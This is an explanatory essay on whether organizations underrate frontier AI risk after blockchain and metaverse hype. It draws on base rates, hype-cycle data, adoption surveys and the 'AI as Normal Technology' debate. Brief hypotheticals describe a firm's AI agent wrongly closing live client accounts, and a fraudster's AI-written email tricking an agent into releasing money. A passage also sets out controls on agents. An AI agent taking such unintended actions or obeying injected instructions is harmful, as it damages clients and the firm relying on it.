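# Do organizations misjudge frontier AI risk by treating it like earlier hyped technologies?

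## The question and the ideas it rests on

Organizations judge new technologies partly by old ones. Over the past decade, many companies spent money on blockchain (a ledger that many computers share and update together) and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds for work and shopping). Vendors also promised them more than once that quantum computers would soon matter to their business. Some managers came away wary and must now decide how seriously to take the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). People disagree about whether that wariness leads organizations to prepare too little for AI risk or keeps them from preparing too much.

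Suppose a mid-sized stockbroker wrote off a blockchain pilot in 2022. Late in 2026, its head of technology asks the board for separate funding for defences against attackers who use AI and for controls on the firm's own AI agents. These agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and staff have begun using them for client paperwork. Several directors remember approving the blockchain budget based on a very similar presentation.

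The broker is invented, but Australia offers a close parallel. In 2016–17 the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) set out to replace CHESS, its system for clearing and settling share trades, with one built on distributed ledger technology, which includes blockchain. The markets regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), recounts the history in *ASX admits misleading conduct relating to CHESS replacement project* (2026). In February 2022 ASX told the market that the project was "progressing well" while classifying it internally as "red". That November it paused the work and wrote off roughly A$245–255 million in costs.

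In May 2026 ASIC (2026) wrote to licensed financial firms and market participants about a different technology, frontier AI. It warned that frontier AI was making cyber attacks faster, larger and easier to mount, and said boards should table the letter and discuss it. It told directors not to wait for "perfect clarity", but added that it was not calling for panic. ASX seems to have accepted the warning. In its *Sustainability Report Supplement 2026* (2026), ASX judges that AI is increasing the speed and sophistication of attacks, and commits to keep improving its defences. A company can therefore still recognise AI risk after an expensive blockchain failure, although a statement like this doesn't show how much ASX is spending.

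Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the agents built on them. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many jobs it wasn't specifically built for, such as drafting a contract, writing software or interpreting an image. In December 2026 the strongest models can work through long series of steps with little supervision. They can also find security flaws in software, turn them into working attacks, and combine several minor weaknesses into a serious break-in, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, explained to company directors. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre reports in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview from the American company Anthropic, has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

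The definition refers to a given time, so the systems it covers keep changing. A manager who was disappointed by a chatbot in 2023 had tested something much weaker than what an attacker can use now. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, similarly warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

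### Forecasting from other cases

Directors who think of blockchain when they hear about AI are judging a new case by an earlier one, a method that psychologists recommend. Its best-known illustration comes from the 1970s, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the team met every Friday for about a year and produced a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. He then asked everyone to write down privately how long a full draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

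Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent of the teams he knew of had never finished, and that all the others he could think of had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team a little below average. The members argued for a few minutes and then carried on as though they had heard nothing. The book took eight more years, by which time the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no one ever used it.

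The story illustrates all the terms that the argument about AI needs. The team's estimates were an inside view, a forecast made from the particulars of the case, which here were the chapters already written, the chapters still to write and a margin for error. Fox's answer gave an outside view, a forecast made from the record of similar past cases. A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups the new one, here teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class, and the base rate of giving up was about 40 percent.

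The outside view did better because the record of other teams already included whatever had gone wrong for them. Illness, divorce and trouble with the bureaucracy all slowed Kahneman's team, and nobody would have put them in a plan. Kahneman advises forecasters to start from the base rate and then adjust for what they know about the case. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman from New York should start with the average for women in the city, and raise the guess after learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team.

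Fox's figures were his own recollections, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on them a fluke. He writes that the method gives a rough idea of what to expect "if the reference class is properly chosen", and most of the difficulty in applying it to AI comes from choosing that class.

Fox knew the record that contradicted the team's optimism, yet he shared that optimism until someone asked him about that record. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) treated this as a general failing, arguing that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. With AI, the worry is instead that directors consult the past but pick the wrong part of it, as when one says "we heard all this about blockchain".

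*Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site popular with forecasters, notes that people also use "outside view" to mean giving weight to other people's opinions or looking at someone in the third person. Some want to give up both "inside view" and "outside view" because of this confusion, and the entry points to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 case for doing so, *Taboo "Outside View"*. In Kahneman's narrower sense, an outside-view forecast always needs an actual list of cases.

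Drawing up the list is hard because any case belongs to many classes. Kahneman's textbook was a curriculum project, a government commission, a book by several authors and a first attempt by a new team, and each of those classes would have had its own failure rate. Frontier AI belongs among the technologies that vendors have oversold to companies, but it belongs equally among technologies with uses in every industry, such as electricity and the internet, and among tools that criminals have taken up. The method has no rule for choosing among these classes, and forecasters still dispute how to do it. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but has fewer examples. AI models that can find thousands of software flaws, for example, have hardly any history.

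A base rate also has to count the outcome that matters to the decision. The broker's directors may be right that most technologies pitched to them in the past decade failed to pay for themselves, but for this decision they need to know how often firms like theirs lose money to attackers or to their own software.

### Two kinds of risk, and two ways to get them wrong

The head of technology's two requests correspond to two kinds of risk. Risk from own use is harm that reaches an organization through AI it has chosen to use. For example, the broker might tell an agent to tidy up dormant client accounts, and the agent might close live ones. Risk from others' use is harm that reaches an organization through AI used by attackers, competitors or suppliers, whether or not it uses AI itself. Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official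 says* that AI had played a part in recent penetrations of American and Canadian systems. ASIC and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, warned the financial industry about both kinds of risk in *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), which describes faster and more sophisticated cyber threats and unintended actions by increasingly autonomous agents.

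Some incidents fall under both headings. A fraudster might use AI to write an email that tricks the broker's own agent into releasing money. A supplier might add an AI agent to software the broker has run for years, so the broker chose the software but not the AI.

The distinction matters because a board that thinks AI is overrated can avoid most of the risk from the organization's own use by declining to buy it, but that decision does nothing about attackers. The board also gains nothing by refusing to pay for controls while staff keep using AI agents. In that case, the cheapest measure is probably to give each agent only the access its task requires, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends.

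A board under-prepares when it spends less on reducing a risk than the expected loss justifies, and over-prepares when it spends more. The expected loss is the chance of an incident multiplied by its cost. Suppose that a successful intrusion would cost the broker A$10 million, and that faster patching and better monitoring would cut the yearly chance of one by 60 percent and cost A$200,000 a year. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is A$1 million a year and the measures remove A$600,000 of it, so turning them down is under-preparation. If the chance is 2 percent, they remove only A$120,000, so buying them is over-preparation. The measures break even at a yearly chance of about 3.3 percent.

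Comparisons with blockchain can change that percentage. Nobody can look up the broker's true chance of an AI-enabled intrusion, so the directors estimate it, and a director who groups AI with "things that never happened" will give a low estimate. A firm that could not survive the loss, however, has good reason to pay more than the expected loss suggests. Directors can also be too cautious. Kahneman and Lovallo attribute excessive caution to considering each gamble by itself, which hides how far good and bad outcomes even out over many gambles.

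Official warnings do not settle the number either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organization. This indicates the direction of the change, but the broker also needs its size. Agencies like these also have more to fear from a wave of successful attacks than from companies overspending on security, which is a reason to expect them to lean towards urgency. However, much of what ASIC asks for is ordinary good practice, such as prompt patching, regular reviews of who has access to what, and rehearsed incident plans. A firm that overestimates the AI threat wastes less by doing these things than by buying a specialized product.

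A firm can over-prepare for one AI risk while under-preparing for another. Imagine that the broker's directors, afraid that rivals will pull ahead, buy AI tools for every department, though most of the tools aren't needed. They have over-prepared for the risk from others' use of AI. If they also fail to track what the tools can reach or who answers for them, they have under-prepared for the risk from their own use, and the extra tools make that failure more harmful. APRA saw at least this second mistake when it reviewed large financial institutions in late 2025. APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey, quoted in IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures*, said adoption was "continuing apace" while the systems for governing AI were not keeping up. Her remark does not show whether those institutions had bought more AI than they needed.

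### Hype and the hype cycle

Hype means public expectations of a technology that run ahead of what it has been shown to do. Many managers think of it in terms of the hype cycle, a model from the research and advisory firm Gartner in which expectations rise to a peak, collapse, and then recover. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) divides the cycle into five phases. In the Innovation Trigger, a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, use grows, but there is still more hype than proof. In the Trough of Disillusionment, early adopters report poor performance and low returns. On the Slope of Enlightenment, they begin to see benefits, and others learn how to adapt the technology to their own organizations. On the Plateau of Productivity, it goes mainstream. The cycle often takes three to five years, though some technologies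 drop out along the way, and how many last is disputed.

Calling AI hyped in this sense therefore doesn't mean predicting that it will go away, because in the model expectations recover after they collapse. Gartner offers the chart as protection against four mistakes: adopting too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late and hanging on too long. All four concern a buyer's timing. The broker's board could use the chart to decide when to buy AI agents, but not to predict when attackers will start using them, which is the subject of the first of the two budget requests.

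There are four main views on whether organizations misjudge the risk of frontier AI by treating it like earlier hyped technologies. Some people think vendors are overselling AI much as they oversold blockchain and the metaverse, and that a manager who discounts both the alarming and the optimistic forecasts is using experience well. Others regard AI as an ordinary transformative technology, like electricity or the internet, that will spread slowly enough for organizations to handle its dangers with methods they already know. A more worried group thinks frontier AI improves so fast, and helps attackers so much, that the memory of earlier disappointments leaves organizations unprepared. Researchers who study management fashion doubt that most organizations are assessing the risk at all, and think organizations buy AI or write policies about it largely because others do.

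## The view that AI is one more oversold technology

Managers who group AI with blockchain and the metaverse are drawing on recent, expensive experience. Each time, vendors promised to transform whole industries, investors rewarded companies for joining in, and companies bought before they knew which problem they wanted to solve. These managers are skeptical of both hopeful and alarming forecasts about AI, because many of both kinds come from companies that sell it. Their skepticism rests on how earlier promises turned out and requires no knowledge of how AI works, which makes it an outside view in Kahneman's sense.

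### Blockchain's commercial record

Bitcoin, the digital currency that introduced blockchain, rose from about $900 in January 2017 to more than $19,500 that December, and companies with no connection to it tried to benefit. Long Island Iced Tea Corporation, an American soft drinks company, renamed itself Long Blockchain Corporation. Its shares rose 400 percent overnight although it had no blockchain product, according to the marketing lecturer Gediminas Lipnickas in *The AI hype is just like the blockchain frenzy* (2025). Kodak's share price rose sharply after it launched a vaguely described cryptocurrency called KodakCoin. Experienced day traders started buying shares in such companies just to profit from the surge, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune, *Companies' Stocks Are Skyrocketing When They Pivot to Blockchain* (2018).

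Cheng, De Franco and colleagues (2019) measured how common this was in *Riding the Blockchain Mania*. They searched the Forms 8-K, in which American listed companies promptly report important events, filed from January 2009 to June 2018. They found 736 that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency, from 224 companies, and had enough data to study 82 of those companies. They called a company "speculative" if its first such filing showed no serious commitment to blockchain and no track record in it, and "existing" if it had either. Speculative companies tended to mention blockchain vaguely, alongside a change of directors or a plan for the future, while existing ones had more to report, such as an acquisition, a product or a decision to accept payment in bitcoin.

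*Riding the Mania of Blockchain*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that speculative companies made up 77 percent of those behind the surge in blockchain filings after January 2017. Their share prices jumped in the week around the filing and lost most of the gain within 30 days. Existing companies saw almost no reaction, perhaps because investors already knew about their projects. The sample is small, but *I Am a Blockchain Too*, a study of 713 announcements around the world, had similar results. Shares gained about 5 percent more than expected on the day of the announcement, and the gains were larger for speculative announcements than for substantial ones. Both studies measured how investors reacted to talk of blockchain, and neither tested whether the projects worked, although Cheng and colleagues add that few companies had developed successful ones.

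Blockchain was discussed far more than it was used. In a Gartner (2018) survey of chief information officers (CIOs), the executives who run an organization's technology, only 1 percent reported any blockchain adoption. Another 8 percent were experimenting or planning to start soon, and 77 percent had no interest or no plans to act. *Blockchain Adoption Abysmally Low* (Ausick, 2018) splits that 77 percent into 34 percent who had no interest and 43 percent who were watching blockchain but had no plans. The 3,160 CIOs worked in 98 countries for organizations with combined revenues or budgets of about $13 trillion, or roughly $4 billion each on average, so most could afford to experiment.

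Most of these CIOs had never bought blockchain technology, which complicates the idea that managers had bad experiences with it themselves. They probably remember the sales pitch, the headlines and perhaps someone else's write-off, such as the one at ASX. They may also remember their own plans. In Gartner's next survey, 60 percent of CIOs expected some blockchain adoption within three years (Gartner, 2019), but only 11 percent had deployed it or planned to do so soon, according to Gartner's release on blockchain mistakes (2019). Gartner suggested that most projects never got past the first experiments.

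Lipnickas also writes that about 90 percent of enterprise blockchain solutions had failed by mid-2019, but gives no source. The number may come from a forecast that Gartner (2019) published that June, that by 2021 some 90 percent of companies' existing blockchain platforms would need replacing within 18 months to stay competitive and secure. But a company may need to replace a platform that works well. In the same release, Gartner cited a forecast that blockchain would add more than $3.1 trillion of business value by 2030, so it was not predicting that the technology would fail. The 1 percent figure supports the sceptics' case well enough without this one.

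### The same pattern in AI

Lipnickas argues that AI began to repeat this history in 2023. Shares in the digital media company BuzzFeed more than doubled after it said it would use AI to write quizzes and other content, but this did not rescue the business. Klarna, a financial services company, replaced 700 workers with a chatbot, but customer satisfaction fell and the company started hiring people for customer support again. The technology news site CNET published AI-written articles full of errors. Lipnickas blames inflated expectations, short-term thinking and poor implementation, and finds the same causes behind Meta's investment of more than US$40 billion in the metaverse.

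Lipnickas calls AI a legitimate innovation that will find its proper uses once the excitement fades, as blockchain found a niche in letting investors trade digital tokens that represent property or shares. He advises starting from a real problem and keeping people in charge of the work. But the article's examples of companies that did badly are too few to show how often this happens, and all of those companies used models much weaker than the ones on sale in late 2026.

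AI, like blockchain, has its own history of hype. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003), Gartner analysts Linden and Fenn classed it as a "phoenix", a technology that repeatedly goes through enthusiasm and disillusionment without stabilizing. They described public fascination with AI as far ahead of what it could do. In the 1980s, companies had bought expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a problem, but these ended up in niche uses. Managers with long careers have therefore heard earlier claims that AI was about to change everything.

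Surveys from 2026 support the sceptics better than the anecdotes do. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Most companies reported no effect, even after nearly four years of heavy selling. The figure could overstate the benefit because it relies on what executives believe, and an executive who has championed AI has reason to see a benefit. It could also miss growth in the benefit because it counts companies, not money, and would stay at 37 percent if the gains at those companies had tripled.

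There is also a gap between AI's performance on tests and at work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reported that no model met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so a buyer who compared them by benchmark would have missed this difference.

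Epoch's results also set AI apart from blockchain. Fable's average is about 82 percent of what a research organization wants from its own staff, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. A single organization's tasks are a narrow sample, but blockchain's sellers never had a product that could attempt such a range of work. Sceptics can fairly say that AI falls short of the sales pitch, but it is harder to say that it does little.

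### How often hyped technologies recover

The sceptic's case so far rests on a few memorable technologies, but a proper outside view needs a base rate. Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, searched for a review of how Gartner's charts had held up and found none. For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), Mullany went through every Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies from 2000 to 2016 and traced what had become of the technologies on them. The firm's short answer was that Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well". Few of the technologies had moved through an identifiable cycle, and Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the Hype Cycle.

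Mullany attributes the hype cycle's reputation to faulty memory. People remember their past predictions as more accurate than they were, and they remember the technologies that succeeded because they still use them. Both tendencies make it seem normal for a technology to disappoint and then recover.

The Economist extended this work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that reach despondency do not recover. Many other technologies become widely used without going through this cycle.

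The two estimates have different denominators. The one-fifth figure is the share of all technologies that complete the cycle, and the 40 percent figure is the share of those entering the trough that recover. If 20 of every 100 technologies complete the cycle, and every technology that recovers goes on to widespread use, then 50 must have entered the trough and 30 never came out. The other 50 never entered it, and some of them succeeded quietly while others faded without attracting much interest. The one-fifth figure is therefore not the chance that a technology will last, because it leaves out those that succeeded without entering the trough. For a technology already in the trough, 40 percent is the better starting point.

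A director who hears that AI is bound to recover from any disappointment, because technologies do, can reasonably reply that most do not. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain, makes this complaint about blockchain's promoters, who used the hype cycle to present every failure as a dip before inevitable success. He points out that at the bottom of the trough, nobody yet has evidence that the technology will recover.

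Studies differ on how often technologies follow the hype cycle. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which followed the cycle's general shape. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found results that did not fit the model. The studies probably differ in which technologies they include and in how closely a path must match the curve to count as following it.

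### Problems with the charts as data

A base rate taken from Gartner's charts depends on how Gartner's analysts place technologies on them. Linden and Fenn explain that analysts do this by consensus, relying more on hype than on apparent maturity early in the cycle and giving hype less weight as evidence of performance and use accumulates. The curve's height therefore mostly reflects publicity on the left of the chart and something closer to usefulness on the right. A technology can also appear at different points on different charts in the same year. In 2003, speech recognition was climbing towards general use in call centres but was still in the trough on desktop computers.

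Analysts negotiate where to place each technology on the curve, and dozens may argue over a single chart. They try never to move a technology backwards because that would look like admitting a mistake, though they did so with two kinds of AI service in 2024. A technology's path along the curve therefore partly reflects the analysts' reluctance to change their minds.

Analysts also use judgement in deciding what goes on the chart. Space is limited, and they pick the technologies they think will interest Gartner's clients, so some important ones appear late or not at all. Gerard notes that the smartphone appeared on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2006 without ever having been at the peak. Mullany found that Gartner had missed the early stages of most of the important technologies adopted since 2000. Some technologies disappear from one year to the next, and whoever is counting must decide whether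 each of these failed, merged into something else or became too ordinary to list.

These faults do not all bias the base rate in the same direction. Leaving out quiet successes makes new technologies in general look less likely to succeed than they are. That omission matters less for the manager's question, which is only about technologies that vendors have hyped. Counting a technology as a failure because it left the chart would distort the base rate more. Gartner later limited how long a technology may stay on a chart to three years, which makes this mistake more likely in any count that includes recent editions.

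The curve may also be a weaker guide to a technology's maturity than its users suppose. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can make expectations rise, fall and recover, even if the technology's maturity doesn't change. If they are right, renewed enthusiasm is weak evidence that a product has improved, and a collapse is weak evidence that it has failed. The Economist's six in ten is best read as a rough figure. It could easily be five or seven, but only a much larger error would make recovery the normal outcome.

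### AI and blockchain at a similar age

The next step is to adjust the base rate for what is known about AI. The obvious comparison is with blockchain at the same age, but AI's age is hard to define. Blockchain was nine years old, counting from Bitcoin's launch, when Gartner reported in 2018 that 1 percent of CIOs had adopted it. AI has existed in some form for decades, but the current wave of selling began with ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

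Counting from ChatGPT's release is fairer for comparing two sales campaigns, and by that measure AI spread far faster. The U.S. Census Bureau reported in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) that 17 to 20 percent of American businesses were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) that the Bureau's survey put the share at a quarter by December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60 percent.

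Gartner surveyed technology chiefs at large organizations, while the Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes, most of which are small and use less AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, puts AI use at 18 percent of firms at the turn of 2026, but 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Gartner's sample of large organizations would therefore probably show an even wider gap between the two technologies.

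The gap also looks wider than it is because AI is easier to try. A business counts as an AI user if it uses AI in any of its functions, which might mean one person drafting emails with a chatbot. Trying blockchain took a project, a budget and skills that few people had. Of the CIOs who had invested in blockchain or planned to soon, 23 percent told Gartner that it needed more new skills than any other technology.

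In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Joining the two series therefore overstates growth. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) uses only data from before the change and finds that adoption grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

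Firms have also adopted AI at roughly the rate they planned. According to the Federal Reserve, about 9 percent planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and actual use was close to that by the end of June. At the turn of 2026, firms expected use to reach 22 percent within six months, and by December it had passed that level. With blockchain, 60 percent of CIOs expected to have it in their organizations within three years, but only 11 percent had deployed it or were close to doing so, and there was little sign that the other 49 percent would follow. The comparison is loose because the CIOs were looking further ahead.

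Employees have taken up AI faster than their employers. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter. Only 16 percent used it daily, so most of this use is occasional. Still, hardly anyone used blockchain at work unless told to. People choosing a tool for themselves is some evidence that it is useful to them, even if the benefit never appears in the company's accounts.

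These figures seem inconsistent with where Gartner placed AI. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that in August 2024 Gartner put generative AI, which produces text, images and code, past the peak and heading into the trough. That June, according to 404 Media, Gartner had said that generative AI had in most cases not yet delivered the expected business value. By Linden and Fenn's markers, a technology in the trough has reached less than 5 percent of its potential users, and the plateau begins at about 30 percent. In late 2026 a quarter of businesses use AI, and the share is higher when larger firms are given more weight, so AI looks close to the plateau. Use has grown rapidly while returns have disappointed, a combination that Gartner's single curve doesn't allow for.

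Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez tested whether generative AI had entered a trough of disillusionment, in a study that the business school Esade summarizes in *Has the AI hype peaked?*. They tracked venture capital investment, new companies, website visits, Google searches and news coverage, which they expected to fall if people were becoming disillusioned. Media attention fluctuated, and website visits dipped in mid-2023, which the researchers suspect was due to university holidays. Overall, they found strong growth and no trough.

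A sceptic does not have to accept their conclusion, because investment, searches and news coverage measure excitement, which rises in a bubble as well as in a lasting boom. Google searches for blockchain climbed throughout 2017 and peaked in the same month as Bitcoin. The continued growth of these measures for AI rules out a collapse so far, but not a future one. Website visits are better evidence, because someone who has given up on a tool stops opening it. The duration of the growth also supports their conclusion, since interest in blockchain peaked within about a year of taking off and interest in AI has kept growing for several.

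### Updating the estimate

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with evidence about adoption. The new odds that a technology will last equal the odds before looking at how widely people use it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the technology were going to last than if it were going to fade.

A director might accept that AI fell into the trough in 2024 and start from The Economist's estimate that six in ten technologies do not come back. The odds that AI lasts would then be 4 to 6, a probability of 40 percent. If adoption as wide as AI's is eight times as likely among technologies that last as among those that fade, the odds rise to 32 to 6, a probability of about 84 percent. The eightfold ratio would hold if, for example, 40 percent of the technologies that last reached a quarter of businesses within four years and only 5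 percent of those that fade ever did, though all three of these numbers are illustrative.

The answer depends heavily on that ratio. If wide adoption were only twice as likely for lasting technologies, perhaps because a chatbot costs so little to try, the odds would be 8 to 6 and the probability about 57 percent. A probability of 90 percent would require a ratio of 13.5. A director should also apply the ratio only once, because the Census Bureau and Gallup are both measuring the spread of the same tools. Treating their figures as two pieces of evidence, each worth a factor of eight, would make the director overconfident.

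The same calculation can include the profit figures. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a flat 37 percent is twice as likely for a technology that will fade as for one that will last. The odds that AI will last then fall from 32:6 to 32:12, and the probability falls from 84 percent to about 73 percent. Someone who began as a firm sceptic and accepts these numbers should now expect AI to last, but still see more than one chance in four that it won't.

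A technology can last and still earn its buyers less than they paid for it, so a board can believe the 84 percent probability and turn down most of the AI products that vendors offer. Neither that probability nor Gartner's chart predicts what attackers will do, since they can keep using a technology that companies have given up on.

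## The view that AI is an ordinary but transformative technology

A manager who expects AI to last can still think that organizations should handle its dangers much as they have handled those of other technologies. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform most industries. They call AI "normal" because they think it will probably follow a similar course, and that people can and should stay in control of it.

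This comparison does not include blockchain. In a guide to the essay that they published that September in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, the two write that AI will not become "a niche like crypto that most people can ignore". Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, but their argument assumes that models will keep improving, perhaps very quickly. They doubt only that better models will quickly change the economy. Their argument therefore does not support a director who votes against the broker's AI controls because last year's chatbot was poor, which is the kind of reasoning a blockchain sceptic would use.

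### Why better models change organizations slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws or a different kind of company. Each stage has its own limit on speed, so a sudden advance in the laboratory can take many years to affect the economy.

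AI products lag behind AI methods partly because a system that usually works may still fail too often to be useful. The chess program AlphaZero learned to beat every human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely let unfinished cars practise on public roads at scale. Test scores can make AI seem closer to practical use than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recall of legal knowledge and leaves out much of what lawyers do.

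Adoption is even slower where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to check, as hospitals found with a sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

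Even a reliable product may bring little benefit until the organization around it changes. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. They benefited once they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity had still barely affected the productivity statistics.

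The essay's main figures on AI use come from August 2024, when 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has spread since, though most of it is still occasional. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". The share of companies that report any effect on profit has stayed flat, which also fits this view, since it expects gains only after firms reorganize. But low returns after four years are just as consistent with a technology that will fade, as sceptics expect, as with one that will take 20 years to pay off, so a board can't use them to choose between the two views.

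### Keeping AI under control

The essay's case for safety is separate from its case for slow economic change. Many people who worry about AI expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and doubt that anyone could control it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the danger comes from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that organizations decide how much power to give an AI system, and that people who use AI become more capable as it improves. They expect people to spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

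People can supervise AI agents without approving every action. A person who must sign off on hundreds of routine steps soon starts approving them without checking, and a firm that insists on it may lose business to a less careful rival. Other industries have better methods that the broker could adapt. It could give each agent access only to the accounts it is working on, make account closures reversible for 30 days, and add a circuit breaker that halts an agent if it closes more than a set number in an hour. An auditor could also check samples of the agents' work. None of these controls requires knowing whether the model has good intentions.

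Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to encourage such controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Their evidence includes self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety culture and outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and the essay gives a counterexample in social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product and companies have had less reason to prevent it. If an agent closes live accounts, the harm is like a car crash, because clients complain within the day. If it gives slightly worse advice for two years, the harm is more like that of social media, and the broker may never find out.

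The essay also assumes that organizations test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. This reasonably describes how hospitals and airlines behave, but it fits less well with what APRA saw in Australian finance, where AI adoption was outpacing firms' ability to govern it.

### What the view asks of an organization

On this view, an organization should prepare for AI with methods it already has. An attacker trying to break into the broker might use AI to write a convincing email to an employee. The model cannot distinguish that email from marketing, so training models to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection. The broker is better protected by email filters, browser warnings, restricted access and staff training, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to work against AI-written attacks once strengthened. The broader aim is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and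 recover from it, which requires measures such as tested backups and a rehearsed incident plan.

The view gives little reason to plan for a sudden superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from an AI that acts against its makers' intentions a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement will show in advance whether it will happen.

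They also distrust attempts to put a probability on AI catastrophe because they see "no useful reference class" for it, though they are willing to use past technologies to predict how fast AI will spread. They advise policymakers to prefer measures that help whichever forecast is right, and a company can apply the same test. If faster patching by itself cost the broker A$50,000 a year and cut the chance of a A$10 million intrusion by 30 percent, it would pay for itself at any yearly chance of intrusion above about 1.7 percent. The directors could then buy it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

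### The critics

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mainly to readers wishing it were true. It calls for urgent work on governance and on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend. Wishful thinking may explain why people share an argument, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right. Directors who dislike spending money on controls have an equal motive to believe the comparison with blockchain.

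In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura reduces the disagreement to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, only better. If it will, comparisons with electricity fail, because electricity could not learn to run a factory. As a way to get there, theahura proposes paying people to record themselves doing a task and training the next model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what an organization knows is unwritten, and that AI has to learn it through use, one industry and sometimes one company at a time. Recordings would capture some of this knowledge, but probably less about rare emergencies, which matter most for safety.

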